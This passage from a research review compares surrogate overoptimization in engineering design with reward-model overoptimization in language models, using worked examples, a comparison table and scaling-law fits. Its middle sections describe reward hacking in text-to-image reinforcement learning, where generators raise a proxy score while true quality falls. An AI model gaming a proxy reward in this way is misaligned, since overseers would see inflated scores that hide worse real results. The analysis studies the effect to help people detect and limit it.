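*Physics-Informed Uncertainty Enables Reliable AI-driven Design*, the radio-surface study, is a good place to try this because it includes solver results for 10,000 random tiles. Few of the tiles used for training came within 0.05 of either target, while most of the swarm searches with a shared best ended with a predicted distance below 0.05. If ten of the 10,000 random tiles had predictions that good, the searches applied at least as much pressure as best-of-1,000, or 5.9 nats. If only one did, they applied at least as much as best-of-10,000, or 8.2 nats. Both values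 fall within the range that Gao and colleagues measured, so thirty iterations of this swarm may have applied about as much pressure as their best-of-n experiments.

The percentile can't determine an equivalent n for the six-dimensional car search in section 4. The optimized cars had lower predicted drag than every dataset car that met the same limits, so their percentile is 100 and the equivalent n could be anything above the number of those dataset cars.

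Extrapolating beyond the random sample doesn't solve the problem. Suppose a search finds a design whose surrogate score is 10 standard deviations above the average random design. Finding one that good by random sampling would take about 10²³ draws if random scores are normally distributed, but only about 60,000 if they have an exponential tail. A sample of 10,000 designs contains no scores that extreme and can't reliably show which estimate is right.

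Even a known percentile doesn't determine the gap. Section 2 described a surrogate with 1,000 design variables whose error consists of small, steep ripples. Suppose true performance has a standard deviation of 1 and a gradient of length 1. About one random design in 20,000 scores 4 on this surrogate, and error contributes only 0.19 points of that score on average. A gradient search that starts from an average design mainly climbs the ripples, because their combined slope is about 22 times as steep as that of true performance. When the search reaches a score of 4, and therefore the same percentile, nearly all of the score is error, so the gap is about 20 times as large as for the random design.

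When searches use the same surrogate, researchers can compare them at equal surrogate scores instead of using percentiles. *Explore or Converge?* (2026) trained image generators with each method until a learned aesthetics score approached 6.0, then compared the images on other measures. This is a fair way to choose between methods, but it can't be used to compare image generation with drag optimization, because an aesthetics score of 6.0 has no equivalent in drag.

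### Studies between the two fields

A search limited mostly to preprints found no study that fits either reward-model formula to results from engineering design, molecules, proteins or image generation. Because the literature is large, this is only weak evidence that none exists. The closest work is by Rafailov and colleagues, who applied the formula to a different training method but stayed within language models.

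Several studies use the same set-up as reward-model research but don't test its curves. *Diversity By Design* (2025) describes offline model-based optimization as training a policy whose designs maximize an "oracle reward", with a learned surrogate in place of the oracle. Under this description, a car design and a chatbot's answer are both outputs of a policy, but that doesn't imply any particular rate at which the gap between predicted and true performance grows.

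Image generation provides the closest thing to a measured link between engineering surrogates and reward models, since researchers often track a second score that the search doesn't optimize. In *Beyond VLM-Based Rewards* (2026), the proxy and a held-out preference score rose together at first. Later the held-out score stalled or fell, while the proxy fluctuated or levelled off. The generator had learned to add people who weren't in the prompt and to drift towards an anime style. The early part resembles the curves of Gao and colleagues, but a proxy that levels off doesn't fit the line c·d.

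*Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* tracked many scores over about 3,000 steps. Generators trained on a reward for matching the prompt kept improving on that reward while their scores for human preference and aesthetic quality fell. These scores also come from learned models, so they are weaker evidence than a solver run. They measure different qualities from the reward, so part of the decline may be a real trade-off between matching the prompt and making an attractive image, rather than an error in the reward.

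*PairIT* (2026) compares final results with and without a penalty for moving away from a starting molecule. Without the penalty, the policy settled on molecules that the property model overrated and that had almost nothing in common with the starting molecule. One success measure fell to 0% in a task about entering the brain and to 22% in one about blocking HIV. With the penalty, predicted activity stayed high and the molecules remained similar to their starting points. The failure without the penalty is the same kind as overoptimization of a reward model, but the paper compares only penalty settings and doesn't plot a curve against optimization pressure.

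The table sets the main measurements side by side.

| Study | Pressure axis | Source of truth | Range covered | Did true performance fall? | Law for pressure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues, best-of-n | Candidates | Gold reward model | Up to 60,000 (10 nats) | Yes | Fitted up to 1,000, then predicted the rest well |
| Gao and colleagues, reinforcement learning | KL divergence | Gold reward model | More KL than best-of-n | Yes | Fitted, with a weaker test on later data |
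| Rafailov and colleagues | KL divergence | GPT-4's choices | Seven values of β | Yes | Fitted to the measured win rates |
| Aouad and colleagues | Candidates | Gold reward model | Up to 8,192 (8 nats) | Not part of the fit | None; the law is for data |
| *Physics-Informed Uncertainty Enables Reliable AI-driven Design* | Swarm iterations | Solver | 30 iterations | Stayed well below the prediction | None |
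| Yang and colleagues, reinforcement learning | Iterations | Reference network | Past iteration 80 | Yes, in one run | None |
| Kranjčević and colleagues, no retraining | Generations | Tracking program | Generation 1,000 only | One point can't show it | None |
| *ShapeBench*, airfoils | Finished designs | XFOIL | Endpoints | Endpoints can't show it | None |
| Rachman and colleagues | Library size | Laboratory tests | 7 million to 2.6 billion | No clear trend | None |
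| *Pref-GRPO* | Training steps | Visible image quality | Past step 160 | Yes | None |

The only law that has passed a test of predictions made in advance is the one for best-of-n with language models. None of the engineering cases in the table has enough points on a shared axis to estimate a, b and γ.

### One mechanism or a loose resemblance?

Selection favours overestimated candidates in both fields, and Ben-Haim's proof in section 2 holds for any kind of candidate with unbiased estimates. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) reports that true performance also rises and then falls across a wide range of reinforcement learning environments with no language model. Aouad and colleagues summarize the paper's explanation as a geometric one, in which optimization pushes the policy to the boundary of what is possible, where the proxy and the true reward disagree.

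A design with two variables shows how a boundary can do this. Let true performance be 3x − y, let the surrogate predict x + y, and suppose x can't exceed 1. A gradient search starts at zero and raises both variables equally until x reaches its limit, after which it can raise only y:

| x | y | Predicted | True | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
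| 1 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| 1 | 3 | 4 | 0 | 4 |

The surrogate is exactly right along the first part of the path, and then every step makes the design worse. Engineering searches often reach such limits. In *ShapeBench*, 13 of the car's 20 variables did. This supports a shared mechanism, but the curve has a sharp corner instead of the smooth bend of the reward-model formulas.

Reinforcement learning produces both smooth and sudden declines. Gao and colleagues cite a theoretical model by Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell with curves very similar to their own, and experiments by Pan and colleagues in which some environments showed sudden transitions. The shape of the decline therefore depends on more than whether the application is language modeling or engineering.

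Averaging may explain part of the difference. Gao and colleagues averaged over many questions, while the DNA search that split suddenly around iteration 80 was a single run. Suppose true performance in each of many searches rises by 1 per step but has a 10% chance at every step of dropping permanently to zero. Each search fails suddenly, but the average across searches rises to about 3.5 after ten steps and then declines gradually, to 2.4 after 20 steps and 1.3 after 30. A fair comparison would require averaging many engineering searches or examining reward-model curves one question at a time.

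A good fit to an engineering curve would also be weak evidence of a shared law, because almost any smooth curve looks like a parabola near its peak, and the best-of-n formula is a parabola in d. The true performance in Section 2's one-variable example, x − 0.1x², matches the formula exactly if x is the distance, even though the example involves no KL divergence, random sampling or language model. To show that the two fields share a law, researchers would have to predict true performance at pressures they hadn't yet measured, as Gao and colleagues did.

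Existing data allow a rough test of the rule about half of the predicted gain. For the optimized car in section 1, the surrogate predicted drag 0.0301 lower than that of the best comparable car, and the gap was 0.0020, or 7% of the predicted gain. In the 2,048-dimensional search with the flow-corrected method, the gap was 42% of the predicted gain, including an unknown contribution from friction. If the best-of-n formula applies with c at least as large as a, both searches stopped before their turning points, but nobody simulated enough cars along either path to check this.

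The DNA searches are harder to reconcile with the formula. In some of the gradient searches in section 3, true performance fell while the gap may still have been negative. The best-of-n formula allows a negative gap at the turning point only if c is less than half of a, so the surrogate's score would initially have to rise less than half as fast as true performance. This could happen if the training data contained no excellent designs, as in the DNA study. Engineering datasets often lack them too, whereas Gao and colleagues rescaled their proxies to match the gold model's preferences. An engineer who waited for the gap to reach half of the predicted gain would have missed the decline in these searches.

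The evidence that engineering surrogates and reward models share a mechanism is currently stronger than the evidence that they follow the same equation. The selection effect is general, but how fast the gap grows depends on the surrogate's errors, the search method and the design constraints. Engineers therefore have good reason to expect overestimates and to watch for a turning point, but the evidence doesn't justify reusing a reward model's values of a and b or assuming that the curve will be smooth.
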